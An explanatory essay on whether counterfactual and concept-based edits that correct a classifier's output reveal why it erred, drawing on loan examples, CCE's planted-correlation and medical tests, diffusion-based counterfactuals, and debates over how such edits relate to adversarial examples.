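# Explanations that correct a model's output and explanations of why it erred

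## What a counterfactual explanation is, and three things "why it erred" can mean

A counterfactual explanation describes how an input would have had to differ for a machine-learning model to give a different output. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed using these explanations to explain automated decisions to the people they affect. Lawyers disagreed at the time over whether the European Union's data protection law gave anyone a right to an explanation. In the paper's example, a refused loan applicant learns that the reason was their annual income of £30,000, and that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. This doesn't require the lender to describe the inside of its model or the applicant to understand it.

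Engineers have since applied the same kind of statement to model errors. When a model gets a case wrong, they search for a small change that makes the output right, and they treat that change as an explanation of the mistake. Researchers disagree about whether this is justified, partly because "why it erred" can mean at least three different things.

### Predictions and targets

Much of the research concerns classifiers. A classifier takes the features of a case, such as an applicant's salary and bank balance or the pixels of a photograph, and returns a label. Many classifiers first compute a score, a single number that summarises the case (often an estimated probability), and then compare it with a threshold. The textbook chapter *Score Functions, Calibration, and Fairness* gives 0.5 as a common threshold. scikit-learn's guide *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*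 explains why a lender might choose another. In the German credit records that the guide uses, mistaking a bad borrower for a good one costs five times as much as the reverse. A lender that demands a higher score for this reason will refuse some people it would have accepted before, even though nothing about them has changed.

The prediction is the label the model outputs. The target is the fact in the world that the prediction should match, such as whether an applicant would repay or whether an animal is a zebra. The model errs when the two differ. *A framework for causal concept-based model explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the distinction with a model that returns the same label for every input. That model will sometimes be right, but its output has no connection with the target.

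They add that the prediction and the target have different causes even when a model is always right. The features cause the prediction through the model, but they rarely cause the target. Often the target causes the features. For example, a photograph contains stripes because the animal is a zebra. Painting stripes onto a photograph of a horse might change the prediction, but the animal would still be a horse.

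### The basic search

Finding a counterfactual explanation is an optimisation problem. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, write it in a form close to this:

minimise d(x, x′) over all x′, subject to h(x′) = y′ and x′ ∈ P

Here x is the original case, x′ is a candidate for the altered case, and h is the model, which stays fixed. The desired output is y′, and d measures the distance between two cases. P is an optional set of plausible cases, meaning cases that could realistically occur. Among the plausible inputs that would produce the desired output, the search finds the one nearest to the original.

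In their loan example, an applicant earns $75,000 a year and has $25,000 in the bank. The model adds the salary to five times the balance and grants the loan if the total reaches $225,000. This applicant's total is $200,000, so the model refuses. Raising either the salary to $100,000 or the balance to $30,000 would bring the total to $225,000. The balance change is smaller in percentage terms (20% against 33%), so a search that measures distance this way returns the explanation that the applicant would have received the loan with $5,000 more in the bank.

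"Nearest" depends on d, which somebody has to choose. Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each feature by that feature's typical spread in the data, then add up the results. This favours explanations that alter only a few features. They also tried other measures on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. For each student, they looked for values that would have produced an exactly average prediction. One student had a grade average of 3.1 and an exam score of 39. Under plain squared distance, the answer was a grade average of 1.5 and an exam score of 38.4. When they scaled each feature by its spread, it was a grade average of 3.0 and an exam score of 34.

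*On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) reports that this basic version remains popular in practice. It also shows that finding the nearest counterfactual is computationally hard for many kinds of model. Most tools therefore use heuristics, which return a change that works, usually with no guarantee that it is the smallest one.

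The resulting statement is about the model, so it can be true whatever the world is like. Wachter and colleagues compare it to a statement about a person's beliefs. If someone trusts an acquaintance only because the acquaintance is a Capricorn, then the statement that they would not trust a Gemini is true whether or not birth signs are linked to honesty.

The counterfactual statement is also partial, because it describes only some of the facts the decision depends on. If it changes an applicant's race, the model's treatment of that applicant depends on race. But race may still matter when the counterfactual leaves it unchanged.

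### Concepts as directions

A search over a photograph's pixels can return thousands of tiny changes in brightness, which no one can read as an explanation. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method that uses human concepts instead of pixels.

An image network passes a picture through a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, the activations. We can treat each list as a point in a space with one dimension per number. To find a direction for "striped" in that space, an analyst runs photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs through the network and records the activations at one layer. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of points. The classifier's boundary is flat, and the direction perpendicular to it, pointing towards the striped side, is the direction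 for "striped". Kim and colleagues call it a concept activation vector.

With this direction in hand, one can measure how the network's score for "zebra" responds when the activations shift slightly towards "striped". The measure is a directional derivative:

S = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) is the activations that picture x produces, v is the concept's unit-length direction, and h, in this formula, is the part of the network that turns those activations into the zebra score. If S is positive, a little more "striped" raises the score. A concept edit goes further by changing the input, or the model's internal representation of it, and expressing that change as more or less of a concept. One can, for example, take a full step along v and see whether the label changes.

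The method always produces a direction, even from a meaningless set of pictures. Kim and colleagues guard against this by repeating the training, typically 500 times, and rejecting concepts whose effect is inconsistent across the runs. Passing this test shows that the direction matters to the network, but not that it matches its label exactly. When they sorted pictures of stripes by closeness to a "CEO" direction, the top three were pinstripes, perhaps because of the suits and ties CEOs wear. A concept's direction reflects whatever its example pictures have in common, so an edit along it may change more than the named concept.

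### Causal models and interventions

"Counterfactual" has a stricter sense in the theory of causation. Bjøru and colleagues warn of this difference and call the explanations that the basic search produces "contrastive".

The stricter sense starts from a structural causal model, a set of variables with equations for how each depends on its direct causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as its example. The gas level depends on the connection and the knob, the flame on the gas level and the igniter, and the meat on the flame. Variables whose values come from outside the model, such as the knob's position, are exogenous. An intervention, written do(flame = low), replaces the flame's equation with the new value and leaves every other equation unchanged. If the knob is on high and the flame is forced to low, the meat comes out rare but the gas level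 stays high, because changes pass only from causes to their effects.

Working out what would have happened in a particular case takes three steps, which the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls abduction, action and prediction. The loan example illustrates all three. Karimi and colleagues suppose that people save 30% of their salary, so balance = 0.3 × salary + U, where U covers everything else that affects a person's savings.

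- Abduction infers the background conditions from what actually happened. Thirty per cent of $75,000 is $22,500, and the applicant has $25,000, so U is $2,500.
- Action makes the intervention, here do(salary = $85,000).
- Prediction recomputes the rest with the same U. The balance becomes $28,000, the model's total comes to exactly $225,000, and the applicant gets the loan.

The basic search, which changes each feature independently, gave a required salary of $100,000. The causal calculation gave a figure $15,000 lower because it includes the savings that a higher salary would bring.

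That answer is only as good as the equation for savings. Abduction took a single subtraction here, but it can be far harder. *Chaotic and complex dynamics expose the limits of counterfactual reasoning* describes it as the most computationally intensive of the three steps, since it has to work backwards from effects to causes.

Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020), in *A survey of algorithmic recourse*, distinguish asking what profile would have got the loan from asking what actions would have produced that profile. Answering the first question requires only the relation between the model's inputs and outputs, while answering the second requires the causal relations among the inputs.

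Neither shows whether the applicant would repay. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (2022) distinguishes acceptance, where the prediction becomes favourable, from improvement, where the actual outcome being predicted becomes favourable. According to *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026), existing methods of advising refused applicants typically aim only to change the prediction.

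### Three answers to "why did it err?"

Suppose the refused applicant would have repaid, so the refusal was an error. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) sorts methods for explaining a model's output by the place each one examines, which gives three places to look for the reason for the error.

One kind of answer is about the input. The balance was only $25,000, and a larger one would have changed the decision. Researchers test such answers by altering or removing features and checking how the output changes. An early method for images covered parts of the picture with grey squares.

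"Why it erred" can also refer to the computation. The model multiplied the balance by five, so even a modest balance had a large negative effect on the result. In a neural network, the responsible step might lie in a single neuron, a layer, or a circuit (a small subnetwork), and researchers can test this by disturbing that component while the model runs.

The third meaning concerns the model's training. The model may have learned from records in which nearly everyone with a low balance defaulted and nobody had just spent their savings on a house deposit. The direct test is to remove some of the records, retrain the model and look at the same case again. Zhang and colleagues point out that testing every record separately this way requires a full retraining for each one. Many methods therefore only approximate the test, and claims about training take the most computation of the three to check.

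All three answers can be true of the same error, but knowing one is not enough to know the others. Knowing that a different balance would have changed the decision does not explain why the model gives balances so much weight, or show which other applicants the lender is wrongly refusing.

A repair is a change that makes the model's output on a given case correct. A diagnosis is a true account of what in the input, the computation or the training produced the error. A counterfactual explanation does not always describe a repair, because it gives a change that would produce a requested output, and that output may be wrong. For example, a loan applicant who would default can still ask what would get them approved, even though the model was right to reject them. We can call a change a repair only if we know the correct output.

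Even this two-feature model has several possible repairs. The applicant's balance could be $5,000 higher, the model could multiply balances by six, or the lender could lower the threshold to $200,000. Retraining on a wider set of records might also work. Suppose the gap in the training records caused the error. It would still be accurate to say that any of the first three changes produces the correct decision, but that wouldn't identify the gap as the cause.

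Concept edits complicate this further, because a single edit can seem to explain the error at all three levels. In *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2022) correct the label of a misclassified zebra by adding concept directions to the network's activations. The edit changes the computation, but its result can be read as evidence that the stripes in the picture are too faint, and they hope to use it to understand the limitations and biases of the model and its training data. Each of these inferences needs its own evidence. This leaves open when a repair counts as a diagnosis, and at which of the three levels.

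## The case that an edit which corrects the output reveals the cause

The best evidence that correcting an output can reveal why the model erred comes from conceptual counterfactual explanations (CCE), the method Abid and colleagues used on the misclassified zebra. Their conference slides show another zebra, which a network labelled "African crocodile" with 78% confidence. CCE gave the concept "water" a score of −0.79 and "field" a score of 0.43, meaning that less water and more field would have moved the label towards "zebra". An engineer might conclude that the training set had too few zebras near water, and could then collect zebra pictures from more varied places.

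The inference from a correcting edit to the cause is stronger when fewer edits qualify. Some change to a network's activations will correct almost any output, so finding one is very little evidence of the cause. CCE searches only among changes that a person can name, that stay within the range of real pictures and that involve few concepts. If such an edit corrects the label, the network must be sensitive to those concepts. Abid and colleagues make the stronger claim that the edit can identify what the network wrongly learned in training, and they tested this claim directly.

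### How the search works

The analyst first assembles a bank of concepts. For ordinary photographs, Abid and colleagues defined 170, including objects (mirror, person), settings (street, snow), textures (stripes, metal) and image qualities (blurriness, greenness). For each concept, they learned a concept activation vector in the network's second-to-last layer, using 100 pictures with the concept and 100 without it. They then tested each vector's classifier on new pictures and dropped the two concepts with an accuracy below 0.7, "mouse" (0.68) and "awning" (0.66), which left 168. These steps don't require access to the network's training data.

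CCE then looks for a weight wᵢ for each concept, positive for adding it and negative for removing it:

minimise L(y, t(b(x) + Σ wᵢc̃ᵢ)) + α|w|₁ + β|w|₂ over w, subject to wᵢᵐⁱⁿ ≤ wᵢ ≤ wᵢᵐᵃˣ

Here b(x) is the list of activations for picture x, t is the part of the network that comes after them, and y is the correct label. L is the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the network gives the correct label a high probability. The direction for concept i is c̃ᵢ, scaled so that one unit equals the largest amount of the concept in the pictures used to learn it. The two penalties, with α = 0.1 and β = 0.01, discourage large edits, as the distance d does in the basic search. The first penalty also pushes most of the weights to zero.

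The limits on each weight keep the edit realistic. Let dᵢ(x) be the picture's score on concept i's classifier, positive when the classifier detects the concept, and let Dᵢ be the highest score among the concept's example pictures. The upper limit is then:

wᵢᵐᵃˣ = 0 if dᵢ(x) > 0, and (Dᵢ − dᵢ(x)) / Dᵢ otherwise

Suppose the most striped example scores 4 and a faintly striped zebra scores −1. The search can add at most (4 + 1)/4 = 1.25 units of stripes, which raises the zebra's score to 4. If the classifier already detected stripes in the picture, the search could not add any. Similar lower limits prevent it from removing an absent concept.

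Projected gradient descent solves this problem. It calculates how the total loss changes with each weight, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss, moves any weight that has crossed a limit back to that limit, and repeats until the weights settle. This takes less than 0.3 seconds per picture on one processor. The analyst receives a list of concepts ranked by score.

### Planting a cause and looking for it

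Researchers can rarely check a diagnosis, because nobody knows for certain why a network went wrong. Abid and colleagues avoided this problem by building in the cause. They used *MetaShift* (2022), a collection of 12,868 sets of photographs sorted by context, to train 20 networks to tell apart cats, dogs, bears, birds and elephants. Each network learned from 750 images in which one animal always appeared in the same context. One network's images showed dogs only in snow. This created a spurious correlation, a link between a feature and a label that holds in the training data but is irrelevant to the task. The network relied on it, recognising 76% of dogs in snow and 12% of dogs elsewhere.

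For each network, they took 50 misclassified pictures of the animal without its companion and ran CCE on each one. They counted how often the planted concept appeared among the top three.

Abid and colleagues compared CCE with a simpler version that tries one concept at a time, and with an older method, *CoCoX* (Akula, Wang and Zhu, 2020). CoCoX searches for a "fault-line", a minimal set of concepts to add to or delete from an image so that the network assigns it to another class. The later *CX-ToM* (2021) gives the example of a goat that the network would classify as a sheep if it gained wool and lost its beard and horns. Abid and colleagues had to rebuild CoCoX from its published description, with some changes, so its score may not reflect the original.

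| Method | Share of mistakes with the planted concept in the top three | Typical rank of the planted concept |
|---|---|---|
| CCE | 0.95 | 1.85 |
| CCE, one concept at a time | 0.91 | 2.00 |
| CoCoX, rebuilt | 0.73 | 4.63 |
| CCE on a control network | 0.04 | 32.3 |
| Random choice | 0.02 | 82.65 |

The control result is the most important evidence that an edit which corrects the output can reveal the cause of the error. Abid and colleagues trained the control network on animals in a random mixture of contexts and gave it the same test pictures. If CCE merely described what those pictures lacked, it would have returned the same concepts for both kinds of network. But in 17 of the 20 comparisons, the planted concept never ranked in the control network's top three. The explanation changed with the training data, as expected if it reflects what the network learned in training.

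The exceptions were birds with water (66% of pictures), dogs with horses (50%) and cats with cabinets (18%). With these included, the average is closer to 0.07 than to the 0.04 in the summary. All of these networks started from one already trained on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs, and it may have learned some of these associations there.

CCE also worked with weaker correlations, finding the companion in most of the 20 scenarios once about 20% of the animal's training pictures contained it. In a separate test, Abid and colleagues introduced the cause into the input by gradually turning photographs of 25 green Granny Smith apples grey. For most of the apples, the score for "greenness" rose as the network's confidence in the correct label fell.

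### Whether the planted concept caused each mistake

The score of 0.95 is calculated as if the planted concept were the right explanation for every mistake. The accuracy figures that Abid and colleagues report for each network suggest that some mistakes had other causes. On average, the 20 networks got about 18% of pictures wrong when the companion was present and 50% when it was absent. The mistakes on pictures with the companion may have come from problems such as an odd pose or poor lighting. If such problems are equally common in pictures without the companion, they would account for roughly a third of the mistakes there.

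The network that saw elephants only with buildings shows this most clearly. Its accuracy was 82% with a building and 72% without one, so the missing building would explain only about 10 of the 28 mistakes in every 100 pictures. CCE put "building" in the top three for all of the mistakes it examined. Adding a building might have corrected every one of them, but it is doubtful that the lack of a building caused them all. (The comparison is rough, since it uses 50 pictures of each kind.)

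The set-up makes this outcome likely. Abid and colleagues retrained only the network's final layer, which is linear, and CCE edits the activations just before it. If that layer has weight matrix W, adding an edit e to activations a changes the class scores from Wa to Wa + We. For a given edit, We is the same for every picture, so how much adding snow raises the "dog" score is a fixed property of the network. The picture affects the ranking only through its starting scores and the limits on the concept weights.

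This helps explain how a single misclassified picture can expose a correlation found throughout a training set. It also suggests that CCE is better at revealing what a network has learned than at separating mistakes with different causes. A batch version of CCE, which looks for one edit that corrects many mistakes together, may be better at separating them.

The limits on the weights do make the explanation more specific to the picture. In another experiment, Abid and colleagues trained a network on 50 pictures of dogs with water and 50 of dogs with a bed. When the network misclassified a dog, the one-concept version returned both "water" and "bed", even if the picture already contained one of them. With the limits in place, the score for the concept already present dropped. This is an improvement because a lack of water can't explain a mistake on a picture that already shows water. However,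 the evidence is a handful of examples rather than a measured success rate.

The planted test favoured CCE in other ways. The bank contained the planted concept, and because the test pictures lacked the companion, the limits would normally allow the search to add it. Abid and colleagues also planted only one kind of cause, and did not include errors from wrong training labels, for example, or from partly hidden animals. The result is strong evidence that CCE can recognise a missing companion when that is the problem, but it does not show how often CCE would return a missing companion when the problem is something else.

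The results of tests like this depend on whether the analyst already knows what signal to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in X-rays and dog photographs to test earlier explanation methods, including one based on concept directions. The concept method could detect the tag and the stripes if the analyst already suspected them, but it was less effective for the blur. The researchers also asked 200 people to judge whether a network was fit to use. None of the methods helped participants who did not know what signal to look for.

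CCE requires less of the analyst because it searches the whole concept bank at once. The analyst investigating the dog network doesn't have to suspect snow, but whoever built the bank must have thought to include it. The analyst also has to choose among the top concepts. When the network was trained on images of dogs in snow, "muzzle" and "dog" sometimes ranked first and second, and outside an experiment the analyst wouldn't already know that the third concept was the important one.

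### Mistakes on skin photographs and X-rays

Abid and colleagues also applied CCE to medical networks with no planted faults. They trained one to recognise 114 skin conditions, using a collection of 16,577 photographs. Its accuracy was 20%, close to what the collection's creators had reported. They added eight concepts to the bank for this network, including dark skin, skin hair, zoom and several kinds of blur.

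One of the conditions was allergic contact dermatitis. The training data had 259 pictures of it on the lightest skin tones, 137 on intermediate tones and 24 on the darkest. The network misclassified 24 test pictures of the condition on dark skin. For 23 of them, "dark skin type" was among the three concepts with the largest negative scores, so an edit towards lighter skin would have favoured the correct label.

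The imbalance in the training data supports this explanation independently of CCE. But a network that is wrong four times out of five must also fail on many light-skinned patients. To establish that the shortage of dark-skinned examples caused these 24 errors, we would need to know how often the network failed on the same condition in lighter skin. If it failed nearly as often, the shortage could explain only a small part of the problem.

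For other skin pictures, CCE returned blur, distance from the camera and body hair, which a dermatologist judged to be plausible reasons why the images were hard to classify. This is a weaker test than the planted one, because a dermatologist looking at a blurred picture can't tell whether the blur misled the network. CCE also returned some concepts that made no sense for skin, such as "water" and "ashcan". Abid and colleagues suggest that these concepts resemble skin textures for which the bank had no concept, and they say that users can easily discard them. But a user who discards every odd suggestion may keep only the explanations that already seemed likely, whether or not they are true of the network.

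The second medical network was trained to detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) using only frontal chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.903 on images from the same source and 0.779 on images from Stanford, which included side views. Abid and colleagues selected 150 side views that the network had misclassified. "Lateral view" received the largest negative score for all 150.

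A network that has never seen a side view may well fail on one, as the cardiologist who advised on the study expected. This explanation is probably correct for many of the 150 X-rays, but the test made a different answer unlikely. Every picture was a side view, and the only clinical concepts added to the bank were the two views, two other conditions, gender and age under 24. A harder test would mix these pictures with misclassified frontal X-rays and check whether CCE explained the two groups differently.

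### When the concept is missing or its direction is wrong

Abid and colleagues repeated the planted-concept test with that concept removed from the bank. They thought the concepts CCE then returned nearly always hinted at the missing one. For a model trained on images of dogs with beds, the top five were "sofa", "dog", "bedclothes", "muzzle" and "headboard", and an analyst could probably guess the missing concept from these. For dogs in snow, the top five were "mountain", "car", "dog", "minibike" and "headlight". For elephants with buildings, they were "horse", "cow", "pedestal", "car" and "bucket".

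It would be hard to infer the planted cause from either of the last two lists without already knowing it. CCE also gives no sign that the right concept is missing, since it ranks whatever the bank contains. An analyst could reasonably read the snow result as a problem with vehicles. One alternative to a fixed bank is to build explanations from concepts derived from the image itself, as *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) does.

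A direction in the concept bank can also represent something other than the concept it is labelled with. CCE guards against this with its 0.7 accuracy threshold, but Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) showed in *Probing the Probes* that passing such a threshold is weak evidence that a direction represents its concept. They trained a classifier to detect a concept such as "horse" and collected pictures without horses that it mistook for horses. They then trained a second classifier to detect these false alarms. It could pick out real horses fairly well, although its training data contained none. Over 148 concepts, classifiers trained this way averaged 74% accuracy, against 81% for the standard ones. That average would pass CCE's threshold, so a direction labelled "horse" may pass while largely representing fields and fences.

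CCE's results also depend on which example pictures are used to define each concept. In *Grounding Counterfactual Explanation of Image Classifiers to Textual Concept Space*, Kim, Oh and colleagues drew two random sets of 30 positive and 30 negative pictures for each concept from the CCE bank. The two resulting directions for "stripe" had a cosine similarity of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical directions. CCE ranked the concepts quite differently with each set of directions. In another example, CCE gave "grass" a large negative score for a picture of a green apple with no grass in it, probably because most pictures of grass are green.

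Their alternative, CounTEX, derives its directions from captions using CLIP, a model that places pictures and captions in a shared space. The direction for "striped" is the position of the caption "A photo of striped object" minus the position of "A photo of object". A small network maps the classifier's activations into CLIP's space, where CounTEX makes the edit, and another maps the result back.

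Kim, Oh and colleagues tested CounTEX and CCE on animal and bird classifiers, using lists of the attributes that distinguish each pair of classes. They scored each method on how well it ranked the target class's attributes above the original class's, where 0.5 is chance. CounTEX scored between 0.73 and 0.81, and CCE between 0.58 and 0.71. But the lists describe the animals rather than what the classifier uses, so an accurate explanation would score badly if the classifier told two animals apart by their backgrounds.

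One of their examples comes closer to a full diagnosis. A classifier had labelled a hippopotamus as a rhinoceros, and CounTEX returned "water" as the main concept to add and "field" as the main one to remove. They used an image editor to replace the background with water, leaving the animal unchanged, and the classifier then gave the correct answer. They also looked at the training pictures and found that most of the rhinoceroses stood in fields, while many of the hippopotamuses were in water. The edited picture tested the claim about the input, and the training pictures supported the claim about training. They recommend adding pictures of hippopotamuses on varied backgrounds and retraining, which would have tested the second claim further. The example covers only one picture, but its reasoning is much stronger than a concept score alone.

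### Turning concept edits into pictures

CCE and CounTEX change only activations, so Kim, Oh and colleagues had to edit the hippopotamus photograph separately. Nothing ensures that the altered activations match any picture the classifier could receive. This is a concern because adversarial examples show that networks can change their answers after meaningless alterations. Two methods from 2026 instead turn concept edits into pictures with diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step.

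In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) built a layer of named concepts into the image generator. A user can switch "smiling" from off to on, and the generator redraws the relevant part of the face. A separate classifier detected the requested change in 97.9% of cases, against 99.8% for an earlier method, but the new pictures stayed closer to the originals than the earlier method's did.

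They then asked for beards on women, which are rare in the celebrity photographs they used for training. The success rate fell to 1.3%, against 74.8% for the earlier method. They count this as an advantage because the generator follows the patterns in its data, but it could be a drawback for explaining errors. If a classifier fails on bearded women because its training data included so few, a generator trained on similar data may be unable to produce the image that would reveal the problem. Their experiments measured the quality and success of the edits, but did not test whether the edits identify the causes of mistakes.

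Anyone editing one concept also has to decide what else should change with it. Bjøru and colleagues use a causal model of the concepts, so that making a face "not young" also makes grey hair and glasses more likely. A picture edited this way may be more realistic, but it no longer shows the effect of one visible feature alone.

Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, added a check on the edits. Their method, DiDAE, starts from a ready-made dictionary of directions (6,144 for ordinary photographs). It moves a picture's representation along one direction, up to the most extreme value found in real data, and a diffusion model draws the result. The actual classifier then labels the new picture. DiDAE counts the edit only if the label has changed and the picture, when measured again, has moved in the intended direction.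 It ranks the directions by the number of edits that pass.

They also planted a cause by training a classifier to tell fireboats from lifeboats on pictures selected so that a jet of water was a shortcut to the answer. The water jet direction ranked first. Along it, 444 edits flipped a simplified linear copy of the classifier, 109 flipped the real classifier once the diffusion model had drawn them, and 92 passed both checks. A direction automatically labelled "hertfordshire" had the second most flips on the simplified copy, 309, but only 4 passed both checks.

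Ranking by internal edits alone would have made "hertfordshire" look like a major influence on the classifier. CCE uses only internal edits, but it edits the network's own activations, not a simplified copy, so its losses might be smaller. The fireboat test also shares a weakness with CCE's planted tests. The right answer was certain to be in the dictionary, because Bender and colleagues used the dictionary's own water-jet direction to select the training pictures.

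They then corrected the classifier. The first author looked at before-and-after pictures and marked the misleading directions. They added edited pictures to the training data under their original labels and trained the classifier further. Accuracy rose from 93.4% to 98.1% on pictures without a water jet, but only from 98.8% to 99.3% on pictures with one. Most of the improvement came where reliance on the jet should have been causing mistakes. This connects the shortcut to real errors, which a flipped label alone does not do. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared this type of correction with four others under scarce data and strong spurious correlations and found it the most consistently effective.

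DiDAE also found a previously unreported shortcut in a classifier with no planted fault, which distinguished freight cars from passenger cars. The shortcut was a direction labelled "tracks". The edited pictures showed a view down a receding railway line, often with no car in it, which the classifier classified as a freight car. Among the real pictures with tracks, however, the classifier misclassified only 1 of 17 passenger cars and 1 of 28 freight cars. Adding tracks can change this classifier's answer, but its reliance on them accounts for very few mistakes.

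## The case that such an edit shows only a change that works

An edit can change a model's output and still explain few of its errors, as adding railway tracks did for the train classifier. Adversarial examples are the extreme case. Since 2014, researchers have known how to alter a photograph so slightly that nobody notices, yet a neural network confidently mislabels it. The search for these alterations is nearly the same as the search for a counterfactual explanation. The opposing view therefore holds that finding a change that works is not, by itself, evidence of why the model erred.

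### Two names for one search

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, write the search for a counterfactual explanation and the search for an adversarial example as the same optimisation problem. Wachter and colleagues had already accepted that an adversarial example is "a counterfactual by a different name", but they noted that attacks usually spread tiny changes over many pixels, while their own distance measure favours changing a few features. They also thought that adversarial images fall outside the space of real images and so do not describe a possible case.

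Browne and Swift reject both points. Other researchers have fooled image networks by changing a single pixel, so an edit can be as sparse as possible and still explain nothing. Adversarial images have also fooled networks after researchers printed and photographed them with cheap cameras, so it is hard to call such images impossible.

Browne and Swift argue that the difference lies in the meaning of what changes. An applicant understands "income" and "age", but nobody learns much from the redness of one pixel. The search treats both as lists of numbers. They imagine an explanation for a network whose inner parts had known meanings, such as that a picture labelled "building" would have been labelled "car" if the neuron for hubcaps had an activation of 0.87 instead of 0.32. In 2020 they doubted that many neurons were so easy to interpret. One that researchers had examined responded to cats,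 foxes and cars.

CCE's output is much like the hubcap sentence. Browne and Swift's argument is therefore a reason to prefer concept edits to pixel edits, as long as each concept direction represents the concept it is named after.

Meaningful features do not always prevent the two searches from giving the same answer, however. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, studied decisions about loans, income and bail, where every feature has an ordinary meaning. They assumed that the model's score is roughly linear near the case in question, with a list of weights w, and that it has to rise by an amount m. The shortest change in straight-line distance is then:

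δ = (m / ‖w‖²) w

Each feature changes in proportion to its weight. With suitable settings, the method of Wachter and colleagues and two standard attacks all return exactly this change. Restricting the search to realistic cases does not distinguish the counterfactual method from the attacks either, because a counterfactual method and an attack solve the same problem when both search within the same generative model and can change every feature.

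Pawelczyk and colleagues then compared which features each method changed most on real income and bail records. When a counterfactual method and an attack were of the same type (both following the model's gradient, or both using a generative model), the average correlation between their feature rankings was 0.90 to 1.00, where 1 means an identical order. For pairs of different types, it was as low as 0.63. They used straight-line distance throughout, not the scaled measure that Wachter and colleagues recommend, which would have changed fewer features. Their results show that an explanation method can return the same answer as an attack, but not that it always will.

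### What makes an altered input an attack

In *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, Freiesleben (2020) argues that counterfactuals and adversarial examples differ even if one search can find both. He imagines a classifier of handwritten digits that is never wrong. One could still find a counterfactual for it, perhaps by changing a 3 into a similar-looking 9. But nobody could fool the classifier, so it would have no adversarial examples. He concludes that an adversarial example must be misclassified but a counterfactual need not be. He adds that a smaller difference is that a counterfactual has to be the nearest input with another label, while an adversarial example only has to be near enough.

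When the inputs are images, the search often produces adversarial examples because the training photographs fill a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values. The nearest input with a different label therefore tends to lie in a region the network has never learned about, where its answers are unreliable.

Freiesleben also gives an example that is awkward for Browne and Swift. A loan applicant claims to have two more pets than she has, and the model approves her. Her false claim is an attack even though "number of pets" is a meaningful feature.

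But his definition does not help much with repairs. Suppose adding meaningless noise to a photograph of a zebra changes the model's label from "African crocodile" to "zebra". The new label is correct, so the noisy picture is not an adversarial example by this definition, but the noise does not show why the model made the original mistake. Any edit that corrects the label without changing the animal passes the true-label test, whether or not it explains the error.

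More usefully for this question, Freiesleben suggests at the end of the paper that adversarial examples be treated as small changes to causally irrelevant features that unjustly influence the prediction. Snow has no bearing on whether an animal is a dog, so by this standard, adding snow until a network recognises a dog resembles an attack, even though anyone can understand the edit.

Researchers still disagree about how to distinguish counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) departs from Freiesleben's criterion and treats a counterfactual as adversarial if the change is small enough. In *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) agree with Browne and Swift that realism cannot separate the two, because some adversarial examples are realistic images, but they think a better distance measure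 can. They measure distance using the internal features of networks that resist adversarial attacks, since these features match human perception more closely. Their method draws a path from the original picture to a real picture of the desired class, then shortens the path while keeping the desired label. On three image datasets, the method gave better counterfactuals than earlier ones.

This is a good answer to the worry, which Oueslati and colleagues share, that a search for a visual counterfactual can end up producing an adversarial attack. It makes the change meaningful to a person, but a meaningful change does not necessarily identify the cause of an error.

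Freiesleben makes a related distinction between explaining a model and explaining the process it models. It may be true that a model would accept an applicant who earned €5,000 more and had one loan fewer. But if she takes five years to reach that income, the bank may then refuse her because of her age, or use a different model. The statement was correct about the model but not about what would happen in the world. Similarly, a true statement about what would correct an error may leave out how the model processed this particular input.

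### A dog without snow

A small invented model shows how this can happen with an edit that is simple, realistic and easy to understand. The model reads two features from a photograph, each between 0 and 1. "Snow" is how much snow there is, and "shape" is how clearly the picture shows the outline of a dog. It outputs "dog" when this score is positive:

score = 3 × snow + 2 × shape − 1.5

| Photograph | Snow | Shape | Score | Output |
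|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dog, no snow | 0 | 1 | +0.5 | Dog |
| The same photograph, greyed | 0 | 0.4 | −0.7 | Not a dog |
| Greyed, with snow added | 0.24 | 0.4 | +0.02 | Dog |
| Greyed, with shape partly restored | 0 | 0.76 | +0.02 | Dog |

The model recognises the ordinary dog. Greying the photograph lowers the shape reading to 0.4, and the model then gets it wrong. The score has to rise by just over 0.7 to correct the output. That takes about 0.23 more snow (0.7 ÷ 3) or 0.35 more shape (0.7 ÷ 2). A search for the smallest change to one feature therefore returns snow.

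The choice of distance makes little difference in this case. Wachter and colleagues add up the changes to each feature, and this method also changes only snow if both features have the same typical spread. With straight-line distance, the formula from Pawelczyk and colleagues increases snow by about 0.16 and shape by about 0.11, so snow still changes more.

But the model normally recognises dogs without snow, so a lack of snow does not distinguish this photograph from the ones it gets right. The picture had no snow before or after the greying, and only the shape reading changed.

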